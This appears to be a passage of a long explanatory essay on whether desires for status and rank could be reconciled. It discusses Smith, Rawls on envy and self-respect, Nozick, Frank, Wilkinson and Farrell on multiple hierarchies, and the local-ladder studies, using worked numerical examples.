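Adam Smith described a similar reform in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He thought that people naturally want praiseworthiness as well as praise, so they want to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. He considered someone who enjoys applause for something they never did merely vain. As evidence, he argued that mathematicians, who can be sure of the worth of their results, cared less than poets about the public's reaction and were less inclined to form factions against one another.

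Smith didn't think the love of praiseworthiness comes entirely from the love of praise. Most people have both, so the reform would strengthen a desire they already have rather than create a new one. Suppose the hospital appoints Helen because it confused her results with another surgeon's, and nobody but her will ever find out. If the post would then seem worthless to her, part of what she wanted was to deserve it. Reflection with full information favours this part of her desire, because a fully informed person cannot be proud of a merit she knows she lacks.

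However, wanting to deserve praise does not by itself remove the desire for rank. Helen might want to be the best surgeon in the hospital, whether or not anyone recognizes it, and only one surgeon can be. The reform needs a further step, which Smith took when he distinguished two standards by which people judge themselves, an idea of perfection and the level that people usually reach. Measured against the usual level, Helen does worse whenever her colleagues improve, but their improvement does not change how close she is to perfection, and every surgeon in the hospital could come closer to it at the same time.

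Smith thought that wise people attend mainly to the idea of perfection and are modest because they fall short of it. Their desires can all be satisfied together, at least in principle. But adopting this standard may change Helen's desire so much that it is no longer the one she started with. If she enjoyed being better than her colleagues, a standard that ignores them offers her nothing to replace that enjoyment. The reform works best for people who used comparison only as a rough measure of how good they were.

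### The case that the wish for superiority remains

In *The Psychology of Inequality* (2018), McLendon argues that amour-propre is "a desire to be best", as Chambers (2021) puts it in a review of the book, rather than essentially a need for recognition. McLendon compares it with the pride of the warrior Ajax in Sophocles' play and with what Augustine called the lust for domination. On this reading, Rousseau wanted to contain the desire and never hoped to make it harmless. He sought to contain it by giving people less reason to define themselves as individuals and by lowering the social value of individual excellence.

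The historical part of this argument is not strong, since McLendon admits there is no evidence that Rousseau admired the relevant part of Augustine's theology. The objections to Dent in McLendon's earlier paper are more useful, because they concern what people want rather than what Rousseau had read. Following Neuhouser, McLendon distinguishes respect, which people are owed as persons, from esteem, which responds to what is distinctive about them, so giving everyone respect would not give anyone esteem.

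McLendon adds that people may take rights for granted once everyone has them. They often do, but this doesn't show that the rights have stopped meeting a need. Healthy people rarely think about their health, but they would be desperate to get it back if they lost it. Similarly, people whom the law treats as inferior usually care a great deal about equal rights.

McLendon's point about merit is harder to answer. Dent is willing to honour superior talent where it benefits others or enriches a person's life. McLendon replies that such honours could make failure worse, because being at the bottom is more painful when you deserve it. Cara can blame her low position on bad luck or prejudice in an unfair society, but not in a fair one, so a reform that links esteem more closely to merit might leave her with less self-respect.

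McLendon also draws on the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed that democratic citizens come to resent any superiority, even a legitimate one. If people expect to be equal in everything, small differences may hurt them more. In the table, equal rights would then not reassure Ann, because she would keep noticing the ways in which Ben was ahead.

McLendon's own practical remedy is country life. Farmers and craftsmen work mostly out of one another's sight, do different jobs, and have less reason to compare themselves. This could make people calmer without changing what they want, and a farmer who moved to the city might become as competitive as anyone there. McLendon grants that no empirical evidence shows the level at which amour-propre becomes dangerous.

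In *The Explanation of Amour-Propre* (2010), the philosopher Niko Kolodny examines Rousseau's view that people become wicked in present conditions but would be good in others, which Kolodny calls the "thesis of possible goodness". He asks how one human nature could explain both outcomes, and finds it surprisingly hard to describe even a possible psychology that would.

Esteem illustrates the difficulty. If people naturally want superiority, better conditions might restrain them but would not make them good. If they naturally want only equality, it is puzzling that society so often gives them a restless craving for more. Kant's suggestion about mutual suspicion is one possible explanation. Another is that people want to count for something and learn from their society what counts, so they have to want to win if their society values only winners.

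If the desire is open in this way, Ann may have no preference between equality and superiority that is independent of the conditions in which she lives. She might want to be first if the extrapolation placed her among people who honoured only winners, but be content as an equal if it placed her among people who respected everyone. The designers would then influence the result by choosing the imagined society.

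### Whether equal recognition would be enough

To see whether equal recognition would satisfy someone who wants distinction, suppose that senior doctors at Helen's hospital stop humiliating junior ones, everyone can speak at meetings, and surgeons can have a say in decisions without becoming head. If Helen then loses interest in the post, she wanted it mainly as protection against contempt. Equal respect has satisfied her desire, which is the one that Dent and Rawls describe.

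She might instead feel that her colleagues are polite to her but don't notice how good her work is. Equal respect isn't enough for her, because they owe an incompetent surgeon the same respect. But she may be satisfied once colleagues whose judgment she trusts appreciate her skill. They can appreciate another surgeon's skill too, although their time and attention are limited.

If Helen has both respect and appreciation and still wants to be above the others, neither reform has changed that wish. Neuhouser would look for a place where she could excel, perhaps outside the hospital, such as singing in a choir. McLendon doubts that such success makes up for low standing in the parts of life that bring most of society's rewards. It would not satisfy someone who specifically wants to be the best surgeon.

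Reform can reduce the conflict even when it doesn't remove it. In the earlier model, *w* measured how much a person cares about each place in the ranking. Suppose Ann's *w* is 10, and 7 of that comes from the fear that people will despise her if she falls. Her loss from falling two places would be 20 in a society where that fear is justified, but only 6 in one where she could count on equal respect. She would still prefer to be first, but she would accept last place in return for much smaller benefits, and would have less reason to oppose a cure that might help Ben overtake her.

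## Rawls on envy, self-respect and a stable just society

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls argues that hostile envy comes mainly from insecure self-respect, and that a just society would make people secure enough to keep such envy weak. Ann's fear of contempt is an example of this insecurity.

### Choosing principles without envy

Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides each person's class, talents, aims and temperament but not the general facts of economics and psychology. He calls this imagined situation the original position. He argues that people in it would choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties. The other allows inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions, and only if the inequalities benefit the people who have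 least. He calls this last requirement the difference principle.

Railton's A+ knows everything about A, whereas people in the original position know almost nothing about themselves. Rawls relies on this ignorance to get agreement. Since people can't tell how they differ, the same arguments convince all of them, and nobody can hold out for a rule that favours them personally.

The parties in Rawls's original position also feel no envy. They want "as high an absolute score as possible" and don't care how it compares with anyone else's. If they could choose between a society where everyone has 10 and one where Cara has 15 and Ann has 40, they would choose the unequal one, because even Cara has more there. An envious chooser who expected to be Cara might prefer the equal society.

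Rawls left envy out at this point for several reasons. Envy tends to make everyone worse off, since envious people will accept a loss to reduce someone else's lead. If the choosers had a particular temperament, the principles would also depend on the philosopher's arbitrary choice of temperament. And he wanted to answer conservative writers such as the sociologist Helmut Schoeck, who treated the demand for equality as an expression of envy. If people without envy would choose these principles, the case for them doesn't rest on envy.

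Rawls returns to envy in a second stage. He imagines a "well-ordered society", which a publicly known conception of justice effectively regulates, and asks whether life there would arouse enough envy to make the system unworkable. If it would, people in the original position must reconsider their choice. This stage tests how people with malicious wishes would react to the result, which Harsanyi's filter never does because it discards those wishes permanently.

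### Envy, emulation and resentment

Rawls defines envy as a tendency to view other people's greater good with hostility, even though their good fortune takes nothing away from one's own. Cara envies Ann in this sense if she would give up 1 of her 15 to see Ann fall from 40 to 20. Rawls calls it benign envy if Cara merely describes Ann's life as enviable, and emulative envy if Ann's example moves her to work for something similar. He thinks emulative envy is socially useful.

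Resentment is a moral feeling, so if Cara resents Ann's income, she must think that it comes from unjust institutions or wrongdoing, and must be ready to explain how. Rawls admits that people often disguise envy as a complaint about justice. One test is whether they apply the same principle when they would lose by it. Observers can also mistake resentment for envy. Villagers in a poor peasant society may believe that total wealth is fixed, so that one family's gain is another's loss. Given that belief, they have good grounds for demanding equal shares, and what looks like envy may be resentment, even if the belief is false.

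People who are ahead can have the opposite vices. Rawls calls them grudging if they want those below them to stay there, and spiteful if they would deny others benefits that they themselves don't need and can't use. B, who turned down extra money because A would have caught up, is grudging in this sense.

Rawls also distinguishes general from particular envy. People feel general envy towards a better-off class for the kinds of goods it has, such as wealth and opportunity. Particular envy arises between rivals for the same thing, as when Helen envies the surgeon who became head of department instead of her. General envy worries him more, because the difference principle could permit very large inequalities between classes.

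Rawls considers envy a vice and normally expects people to overcome it. But he calls it excusable when someone has so much less than others that the gap wounds their self-respect, and nobody could reasonably ask them to feel differently. He doesn't think this envy is irrational, since satisfying it would make the person better off, and he adds that people can resent a society for making them envious.

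### Self-respect as a primary good

Rawls defines self-respect as a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to carry it out. He counts it among the primary goods, the things, such as liberty and income, that people normally want whatever else they want. He thinks it may be the most important of them, because without it people see no point in their aims or lack the will to pursue them.

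Rawls thought a person's sense of worth depends on having a plan that uses their abilities in an interesting way, and on appreciation from people they esteem in turn. Neither requires being the best. An amateur violinist can have both if the music stretches her and the rest of her quartet enjoy her playing, however much better professionals are. Rawls thought nearly everyone in a just society would belong to a group like this, though Robert Nozick doubted that people could have self-esteem without comparing themselves with others.

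### What makes envy hostile

Rawls assumed that three conditions encourage outbreaks of hostile envy. The first is that people lack confidence in their own worth and their ability to do anything worthwhile. The second is that social life often reminds them of this in painful and humiliating ways. The third is that they see no constructive response, so harming those above them seems the only alternative to resignation. Suppose Cara cleans the operating theatres at Helen's hospital. In an unjust society, she might think her life amounts to little, put up with daily slights from the surgeons, and have no way to train for other work.

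A well-ordered society would strengthen Cara's confidence mainly through equal citizenship. She has the same basic rights as Helen, and people treat her as an equal in public life. Cara also knows that the difference principle permits Helen's higher income only because it benefits people in Cara's position. Nobody thinks that income shows Helen is morally more deserving, because the principles of justice don't distribute money according to virtue or excellence.

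Equal citizenship also avoids the conflict over rank, because everyone can have it at once. Rawls therefore wants self-respect to depend as far as possible on the basic liberties rather than on relative income. He allows that income might still affect people's sense of their own worth.

Painful reminders of low position should also become rarer. In theory, the difference principle would permit an enormous gain for the rich in return for a tiny gain for the poor, but Rawls expected the gaps to stay moderate in practice. Pearson (2023), in *Warding off the Evil Eye*, suggests that Rawls assumed very large fortunes would undermine fair opportunity and political equality, which his principles protect. Rawls also expected better-off people not to flaunt what they have, and he thought people mostly compare themselves with others in their own group, so gaps between distant groups would attract little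 attention.

Rawls says very little about constructive alternatives, only that a well-ordered society seems to offer them as much as any other. Cara might train as a nurse or campaign for higher pay. Such options would relieve general envy, but they would do less for a surgeon who wanted a particular post and didn't get it.

### Stability as a test of reflection

Rawls calls a conception of justice stable if people who live under it tend to acquire a desire to act on it. Several of his interpreters see instability mainly as a problem of trust, in which citizens are tempted to cheat or fear that others will. Manolatos (2018), in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy*, argues that envy is a separate threat. A citizen could be certain that everyone pays their taxes and still hate how rich some of them are. Manolatos also points out that Rawls kept the envy test in 2001, after giving up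 another large part of his argument for stability.

The test resembles idealized reflection because the citizens know the principles behind their institutions, the reasoning for those principles and the general facts about society. Rawls doesn't allow a society to control envy by spreading false beliefs. A caste system might keep Cara content by teaching her that nature had assigned everyone a station and that all stations were equally noble. Her contentment might end once she learned that people had made the ranks and could change them. In a well-ordered society she already knows this, so any contentment she has doesn't depend on her being ignorant of it.

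Some of Rawls's remedies for envy hold up better than others under further reflection. If Cara doesn't mind Helen's income because she rarely thinks about it, nobody has deceived her, but Brandt's procedure would make her picture that income vividly and often. Her equal rights could still reassure her then, but the separation between their social groups no longer could. Citizens of a just society might therefore be less envious in practice than they would be after idealized reflection.

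### Whether the choosers should know about envy

Tomlin (2008) argues in *Envy, facts and justice* that Rawls cannot consistently keep envy out of the original position. Rawls treats envy as a fact of human psychology and believes that principles of justice should depend on such facts. The people who choose the principles should therefore know about it.

One answer is that the choosers can know about envy without feeling it. They understand psychology in general, so they can foresee that Cara might envy Ann. But this answer concedes that they should take her envy into account, which makes it unclear why Rawls needs two stages.

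Whether Rawls needs them depends on how much institutions affect envy. In the unequal society, Cara has 15 and Ann has 40, a gap of 25. If Cara loses 0.1 in self-respect for each unit of the gap, she is left with 12.5, still more than the 10 she would have under equality. If she loses 0.3 per unit, she is left with 7.5 and would be better off under equality. If the loss per unit were the same in every society, the choosers could include it from the start, as Tomlin's argument suggests. But if it depends on the institutions, as Rawls believed, they must specify the institutions before they can estimate it. Rawls also allowed the measure of how well off the poorest are to include self-respect if necessary. Severe excusable envy would then lower Cara's score and count against the inequality that caused it.

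### Losing the excuse of injustice

McLendon's worry that failure hurts more in a fair society also applies to Rawls's, and the philosophers Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Slavoj Žižek both raise it. *Zizek on Hayek* (Sanchez 2009) quotes a passage in which Žižek predicts an explosion of resentment in a society based on the difference principle.

Žižek takes much of this from Dupuy. In the London Review of Books' *The Revolt of the Salaried Bourgeoisie*, he lists four ideas that, according to Dupuy, allow people to accept a low rank without humiliation:

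- Hierarchy is the idea that an order imposed from outside fixes people's ranks, so Cara's rank has nothing to do with her worth.
- Demystification is the idea that people rise through social struggle rather than merit, so Helen's success doesn't show that she is better.
- Contingency is the idea that position depends on a lottery of genes and family background, which Cara happened to lose.
- Complexity is the idea that forces beyond anyone's control, such as markets, can defeat an able and hard-working person while a less able neighbour succeeds.

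In Dupuy's view, people feel the worst envy when they think that those above them deserve their position. They can't say this openly, so they complain that the position is undeserved.

This argument works better against a meritocracy than against Rawls, who denies that anyone deserves their natural talents or their starting point in life. In a just society, Cara could no longer blame injustice for her position, but she could still blame bad luck. Explanations that appeal to contingency and complexity would still be true, so she could accept both after full reflection, though she could not go on believing in a natural hierarchy.

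Dupuy's stronger argument, as Kuhn de Oliveira (2024) explains in *The problem of envy in ideal and nonideal theory*, is that modern people regard their gifts and efforts as part of themselves and won't give up the idea of merit. Helen will then believe that she earned her position, and Cara may conclude that she earned hers. Kuhn de Oliveira also cites Thomas Nagel's suggestion that regular rewards for certain talents would affect people's sense of their own worth even in Rawls's society.

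Kuhn de Oliveira replies that the objection applies to real societies, whereas Rawls describes an ideal one whose citizens have a sense of justice and follow its principles. But at the second stage, Rawls is testing whether human psychology would support the principles, so he can't assume that it would. If people who grew up under just institutions still judged themselves by merit, and suffered for it, that would count against the stability of those institutions. It would be weaker evidence about idealized reflection, because a fully informed Cara would see how much her position depended on luck, though she might still bitterly wish that she had been luckier.

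### Envy among near-equals

Reducing inequality may not reduce envy. Kuhn de Oliveira reports Aaron Ben-Ze'ev's argument that people mostly envy those who are similar to them. An employee, for example, minds a colleague's promotion to manager more than a department head's promotion to vice-president. If Ben-Ze'ev is right, smaller gaps could increase envy by making comparison easier, and dividing society into groups would leave people envying members of their own group.

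Pearson argues that Rawls also underestimates particular envy. Rawls wants people to compete for political office and in the economy, and he himself associates such rivalry with particular envy. Fair opportunity could increase this envy because more people would compete and lose. If forty surgeons can apply to be head of department, instead of only two from the right families, thirty-nine will lose instead of one. Pearson's historical example is ancient Greece, where intense competition often led to dangerous envy among peers. The Greeks had institutions for controlling this envy, but most of those institutions would violate Rawls's principles.

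The example is limited evidence, because Greek cities didn't give everyone the equal liberties that Rawls relies on. Rawls also admitted that particular envy is to some extent endemic to human life, and saw no reason why the society he describes should have more of it than others. But Pearson's argument gives a reason to expect more of it in Rawls's society than in one that restricts competition.

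### Envy of the very rich

Jeffrey Green thinks some envy has a proper place in a liberal society. In *Rawls and the Forgotten Figure of the Most Advantaged* (2013), he argues that legislators should regulate the economic prospects of the richest citizens, sometimes even when this brings no economic gain to anyone else. Such limits would help keep inequality at a level that benefits everyone, and would protect civic liberty from excessive wealth. They would also compensate for a liberal society's failure to achieve fully equal opportunity in education and politics. Green replies to those who call this envy that Rawls recognizes a reasonable form of envy as well as an irrational one.

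Suppose a law would cut Ann's fortune from 1,000 to 500 and leave everyone else's income unchanged. If Ann could use the money to buy political influence, her fortune takes away Cara's equal share in political power. Cara's support for the law is then not envy as Rawls defines it, so Green may not need to call it envy. But if Ann's fortune harmed nobody and gave her no unfair advantage, Green's reasons would give little support to the law.

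In *Is There a Role for Envy in a Liberal Theory?* (2014), Frye objects that taking from the rich without benefiting anyone else damages reciprocity, the idea that each person's advantages should also benefit others. But in *The Relation of Envy to Distributive Justice* (2016), Frye allows that envy might motivate people to fight injustice in societies that are far from just.

Kuhn de Oliveira doubts even this, because people tend to envy those close to them rather than the very rich. She imagines a poor white man who had to support his family instead of going to university and now envies black graduates admitted through a diversity programme. His envy is excusable in Rawls's sense, but acting on it would not make society more just.

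### Rawls's evidence

Rawls offers little evidence for his account of envy. He says he assumes that its main root is a lack of confidence combined with a sense of powerlessness, and he cites Nietzsche and the philosopher Max Scheler for this rather than psychological research. His expectations about a well-ordered society are mostly informed guesses.

Rawls's argument holds only if secure self-respect reduces envy, equal rights give even poor citizens secure self-respect, and people care little about gaps between distant groups. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others were true. Cara, for example, might feel certain of her rights and still feel like a failure at work. Showing that envious people tend to have low self-respect would not show that secure self-respect reduces envy, because envy could be the cause. Rawls himself thought that envious people come to place less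 value on what they have. Experiments can help separate cause from effect, and researchers have since used them to test whether self-esteem affects demand for a prestigious credit card. It is harder to test how people would feel in a society that fully satisfied Rawls's principles, because none exists.

### Envy and the wish to be first

If Rawls is right, envy is largely a symptom of damaged self-respect. Once Cara felt secure, she would no longer want Ann to fall, so her extrapolated values would not include that wish. If her institutions kept her so far behind that her self-respect could not recover, her envy would be excusable and would count as a complaint against them. If she were secure and fairly treated but still envious, Rawls would call her envy a vice and leave the institutions as they are. Which description fits Cara depends on how large a gap people can reasonably be asked to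 accept, and people disagree about that partly because they disagree about justice.

This account explains envy better than it explains the desire for rank. Rawls expected that if those below stopped envying those above, those above would probably stop guarding their lead. That is plausible for people who guard it out of fear. But Helen might feel secure, wish nobody any harm and still want to outrank her colleagues. She isn't envious in Rawls's sense, so he gives no reason to expect her wish to fade. He mentions that tendencies to dominate and to submit could also threaten a just society, but he doesn't examine them. He writes that he believes, "though I have not shown", that his principles can cope with them. Helen could compete for the post under fair rules in his just society, and that society's stability would depend on her accepting a loss.

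## Many status hierarchies instead of one

Desires for rank conflict when several people want the same place in the same ranking. Some writers have therefore argued that people could all keep the desire to be first and satisfy it if they cared about different rankings. Suppose Helen loses the contest for head of department but is the best singer in her choir. If she cares more about singing and the new head cares more about the post, each has the rank they most want.

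### Nozick on self-esteem and comparison

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an early version of this argument in chapter 8 of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He held that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with others. In his example, a man in an isolated mountain village sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else there sinks one. He and his neighbours think he is very good until the professional player Jerry West arrives. Similarly, hardly anyone takes pride in being able to speak, since almost everyone can.

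So equality in one respect would not make people feel equal. In *Envy*, a section of his book *The State*, Anthony de Jasay summarizes the argument that if the state equalized incomes, people would compare themselves in other ways, such as by looks or skill with words. Equalizing could even make matters worse, because people can protect their self-esteem by giving extra weight to whatever they do well, and they have less scope for this when they differ in fewer ways. Nozick's remedy was for a society to have no shared view of how much each difference matters. Each person would then have a better chance of finding something that they did well and that at least some others valued.

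De Jasay thinks the danger is remote, because even Mao's young revolutionaries barely reduced the number of ways in which people in China differed. But his account of envy also makes the remedy less promising. He argues that when one inequality is removed, people prone to comparing themselves with others will soon find another in which they are behind. Such people could have many rankings to choose from and still dwell on the ones in which they rank low.

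Rawls held that a group's appreciation is enough for self-respect, and that nobody in the group has to excel. Nozick's kind of self-esteem depends on doing better than someone else, so everyone can have it only if people disagree about what matters.

### Three people and three pursuits

An example shows what the disagreement adds. Ann, Ben and Cara all play chess, sing and run. In each pursuit, first place is again worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

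| | Chess | Singing | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each person's satisfaction with their standing is a weighted average of these points. Suppose each puts 0.8 on the pursuit they lead and 0.1 on each of the others. Ann then gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.7, and so do Ben and Cara. If all three put 0.8 on chess instead, Ben falls to 0.3 and Cara to 1.0.

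| Where each person puts the weight of 0.8 | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pursuit they lead | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Chess, for all three | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| The pursuit in which they come last | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Whenever the three share the same weights, the total is 3, because there are 3 points in each pursuit. The total would be the same with one pursuit or thirty. The gain therefore comes from differences in what people care about, and adding rankings helps only if it encourages such differences. The last row shows that different weights can also do harm. If Ann most admired runners, Ben chess players and Cara singers, all three would feel like failures.

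A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias described the helpful kind of difference in terms of "ponds", the groups in which people compare themselves. A chess player who counts you in his pond can enjoy beating you, and you lose nothing if you don't count yourself in it. But another reader pointed out that somebody can be at the bottom of nearly every ranking. If Cara came last in all three pursuits, she would get 0 whatever weights she chose.

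### Choosing a smaller pond

Robert Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) uses the same image in its title. Frank argued that people care most about how they compare with those they live and work among, that they can partly choose these people, and that some are willing to give up money for a high rank among them. Suppose Ann's work is worth 100 to her firm and Cara's is worth 60. Frank expected their pay to differ by less than that, say 90 and 70. Ann accepts 10 less than her work is worth because she enjoys being the firm's best performer, and Cara receives 10 more as compensation for ranking below her. Ann could earn the full 100 at a firm full of equally good workers, but she would not stand out there.

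This arrangement benefits both only if Ann values the higher place at more than 10 and Cara would accept the lower one for less than 10. It again relies on people caring about different things, since Cara may care more about running. If she minded her rank at work as much as Ann enjoyed hers, no payment from Ann would leave both better off.

Yudkowsky thought that people today compare themselves with too many others. His 2008 essay *Dunbar's Function* is named after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who used primate brain sizes to estimate that humans naturally live in groups of about 150. Hunter-gatherer bands were typically smaller, at 30 to 50 people, and a member could realistically hope to be the best at something important. Today the media keep showing people strangers who are richer or better looking, as if such strangers made up much of the world. If eight billion people lived in bands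 of 50, 160 million of them would be the best cook in their band, but only one person can be the best cook in the world. Yudkowsky accepted that the tendency to compare is an unpleasant part of human nature, but he did not want to rush into altering people's emotions and thought it sensible to consider changing their surroundings.

Yudkowsky didn't think people could keep creating new rankings without limit. Anyone can become the best at playing tennis with a football, but he found that slightly artificial. He called a speciality "natural" if it would arise even without a surplus of people looking for ways to stand out. Physics has natural specialities because nobody can master the whole subject any more. He guessed that the modern world has many more than 50 natural specialities but far fewer than six billion, so there aren't enough for everyone to lead the world in one. The number of specialities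 could catch up with the number of people if people became more intelligent and knowledge grew faster than the population.

Markets may divide large status hierarchies into smaller ones without anyone planning it. The economist Vlad Tarko has modeled how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good changes. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), the model predicts that markets tend to break up the worst positional goods into competing hierarchies, while governments often prop up a single one. This prediction is about supply, so it doesn't establish that people come to care about the hierarchy that suits them.

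### A ranking of rankings

The libertarian writer Will Wilkinson (2006) made the boldest version of the claim in *Out of position*. He granted that only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of any ranking, but argued that "there is no limit to the possible forms of excellence", because every hobby, church and style of music creates a new ranking. Punk rockers compete to be the most authentic, and economists compete to publish in journals that only economists read. Wilkinson concluded that people can avoid conflict over position without government help.

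The political scientist Henry Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, replied that people also rank the hierarchies themselves, so someone at the top of one can see that others are more prestigious. He imagined an office worker whose colleagues despise him but who is a formidable warrior in an online game. A champion Scrabble player gets little respect from people who don't play Scrabble, while even people who have never played football invite champion footballers to parties.

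Wilkinson answered that he meant status as people experience it, which depends on praise, deference or mockery from those around them. The quarterback of a champion school team in a football-mad Texas town feels as important as anyone can. The professional quarterback Peyton Manning is richer and a better player, but the boy never meets him. Wilkinson also doubted that a common ranking exists, since no one can sensibly say whether Manning ranks above the Chief Justice of the United States. Sanchez (2006), in *A Hierarchy of Hierarchies*, remembered that the athletes, hippies, skaters and computer enthusiasts at his school each thought their own group was the best. But he added that narrow comparison can hurt as well as help. A billionaire who compares himself only with other billionaires may envy the few who have several billion more.

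Farrell soon conceded that people often disagree about which rankings count, but he still held that adding more hierarchies would make everyone happy only if the hierarchies were unconnected. He is right that connected hierarchies would not make everyone happy, but in the example of the three pursuits, some of the benefit remains when the hierarchies are partly connected. Suppose half of each person's satisfaction comes from a common ranking that gives chess a weight of 0.8, and half from a personal ranking that gives the same weight to whatever they do best. Ann still gets 1.7, while Cara gets 1.35 and Ben 1.0. The total is 4.05, compared with 5.1 if only the personal rankings mattered and 3.0 if only the common one did.

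Goetz's readers continued the dispute in 2010, discussing the world's best player of the online game World of Warcraft. One reader was sure that this player would gladly trade his position for one as prestigious as being the hundredth-best tennis player. He argued that the desire for status is too deep for people to choose which rankings affect them, and that if they could stop caring about one part of status, they could stop caring about all of it. He recalled that doing extremely well in German competitions and science classes at school only made him notice the orchestra and the debating contests, where he couldn't dominate.

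An opponent made the more modest claim that the gamer might prefer being first in the game and second at tennis to the reverse, while the tennis player preferred the opposite. Both could then have what they wanted, even if they also cared about general prestige. The first reader thought this plausible but irrelevant, because the gamer would still want to move up in the general ranking. Others argued that people evolved to care about those they deal with regularly, so fellow gamers would matter more to the gamer than tennis fans. The first reader replied that online contact lacks the looks and tones of voice that show people they are respected, although several participants knew gamers who met in person.

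Nobody in this exchange had asked any leading gamers. The argument that people who can ignore one ranking could ignore them all is also weak. People have some choice about what they eat but none about whether they get hungry, and the desire for status could be similar. But the more modest claim isn't enough to support Wilkinson's conclusion, since people would still compete for general prestige and somebody would have to lose.

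In a later online debate, one participant objected that many small zero-sum games still add up to zero. The exception, on his account, is a ranking that you care about more than other people do, because you can then gain more from a high place than they lose. Another participant stated two conditions under which new contexts would add value for everyone:

- Status inside the context must matter to its members as much as outside status would if the context didn't exist.
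- There must be no limit on the number of independent contexts that people can create.

Farrell's office worker fails to meet the first condition if his victories at night only partly make up for his days. The second condition is doubtful because a ranking needs people in it. A reader of Farrell's post who played the board game Go estimated that the United States had about 10,000 active players, spread over 44 amateur levels. When only five turned up at a club, there might be no sensible pairing among them. In the extreme case, where everyone has a private ranking, nobody is above or below anyone else.

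### The local-ladder studies

If people care more about their standing in small groups than in society as a whole, small hierarchies could satisfy more of them than one large one. Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011) tested this in four studies in *The Local Ladder Effect*. They compared socioeconomic status, measured by income and sometimes education, with "sociometric" status, the respect and admiration a person has in face-to-face groups. Their measure of well-being combined life satisfaction and experiences of positive and negative emotions.

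In the first study, 80 students in 12 groups, such as sororities, rated their own and one another's status and reported any leadership posts. A student whose status was one standard deviation higher had well-being about 0.35 standard deviations higher. For family income relative to the rest of the group, the difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The second study surveyed 315 people across the United States about the three groups that mattered most to them. Sociometric status again predicted well-being better (coefficient 0.30) than income and education did (0.09), after the researchers controlled for gender, ethnicity and how outgoing people were.

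The third was an experiment in which 228 people pictured a ladder with ten rungs and compared themselves with the people at the top or the bottom. The ladder stood for respect for some participants and for wealth, education and jobs for others. Those who compared themselves with the least respected people reported higher well-being than those who compared themselves with the most respected. Whether participants compared themselves with the top or the bottom of the other ladder made no difference to their reported well-being.

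In the last study, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 116 business students a month before they graduated and again nine months afterwards, when most had moved to a workplace. Students tended to have become happier if their standing had risen and less happy if it had fallen, with a standardized coefficient of 0.22 between the two changes.

These results support Frank's and Wilkinson's view that people respond most to the group around them. They are weaker evidence that higher standing makes people feel better. In the survey and the study of graduates, people reported their own standing, and someone who feels cheerful may assume that others admire them. The experiment avoids this problem, but it measured how people felt just after a brief exercise.

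It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from rank, since several members of a group can all be highly respected and admired. In the second study, the coefficient for sociometric status fell from 0.30 to 0.09 when the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt, and to 0.15 when they instead controlled for how much power people felt they had. Everyone in a choir can feel accepted, so people may not need to outrank others to get much of what they gain from local standing, although power over a group's decisions is harder to share.

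Participants who felt respected in one of their three groups tended to feel respected in the others. The average correlation was roughly 0.35, judging from the reliability figure that Anderson and colleagues give. This counts against the hope that people can make up in one group for the respect they lack in another. General self-confidence could explain some of the correlation, but if the pattern is real, many people resemble a Cara who does badly in all three pursuits.

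### The cost to shared life

In *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines a single world culture that measures everyone by how much money they have earned. The average person there would be miserable, because cooking, scholarship and playing the piano would count for nothing. In a subculture, the same person has far fewer rivals. A programmer can compare himself with other users of one programming language. A contributor to English Wikipedia can compare himself with a few thousand other editors, who may know his name and congratulate him on work that would mean nothing to an outsider. Branwen thinks that even a person at the bottom of such a group benefits from knowing where he stands.

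He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that violence is more common where people's whole worth depends on one pecking order. When another driver insults Pinker, he can remind himself that he is a Harvard professor. But a Harvard professorship impresses almost everyone, and someone whose best achievement was in an online game might get less comfort from remembering it.

The drawback is that people who withdraw into subcultures share less with their neighbours. An American fan of Japanese animation may have more in common with a fan in Japan than with an evangelical Christian in America, and the two Americans may not even agree on matters of fact. Limited time makes this worse, because a person has perhaps eight hours a day after sleep and work, and whoever divides them between mainstream life and a demanding hobby is likely to do poorly at both. Branwen reports this complaint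 without fully endorsing it, and ends by doubting that anyone has the right to force contented people back into the main culture. He admits that splitting a culture into smaller groups might also split the status available in it, so that first place in a small group is worth less.

This drawback may be serious for a theory that looks for agreement among people's values. Citizens who admire entirely different things have less reason to envy one another, but they may also have less reason to pay for one another's schools or trust one another's judgment. If Ann, Ben and Cara stopped competing only because they had lost interest in each other, many people would not consider that an improvement.

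### Whether flattering weights survive reflection

People may give most weight to whatever they do well, as Nozick described. Whether this is self-deception, which idealized reflection would undo, depends on how the person came to have those weights.

Some flattering comparisons rest on false beliefs. Most drivers, for example, think they are better than average. A full-information account would correct such beliefs and remove any satisfaction that depended on them. Nozick's villager would learn how well professionals shoot, but he could then decide that he had only ever wanted to be the best player in the village, which he would still be. Wilkinson's young quarterback already knows about Peyton Manning and doesn't mind. But his contentment depends on rarely thinking about Manning, so it might not survive the repeated, vivid reflection that Brandt required. Wilkinson was describing how status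 feels, whether or not the feeling is accurate. That is enough for an argument about happiness, but a theory of extrapolated values must also account for how much of the feeling would remain if every comparison were accurate.

Other people misjudge the importance of their field. Branwen suggests that those who reach the top of a pursuit are especially likely to overrate it, because nobody would devote a life to chess without believing that it mattered greatly. Some chess champions have claimed, without good evidence, that the game trains people for finance or politics. On reflection, they would give up such claims. Leaders of different fields would also realize that their fields cannot all be uniquely important.

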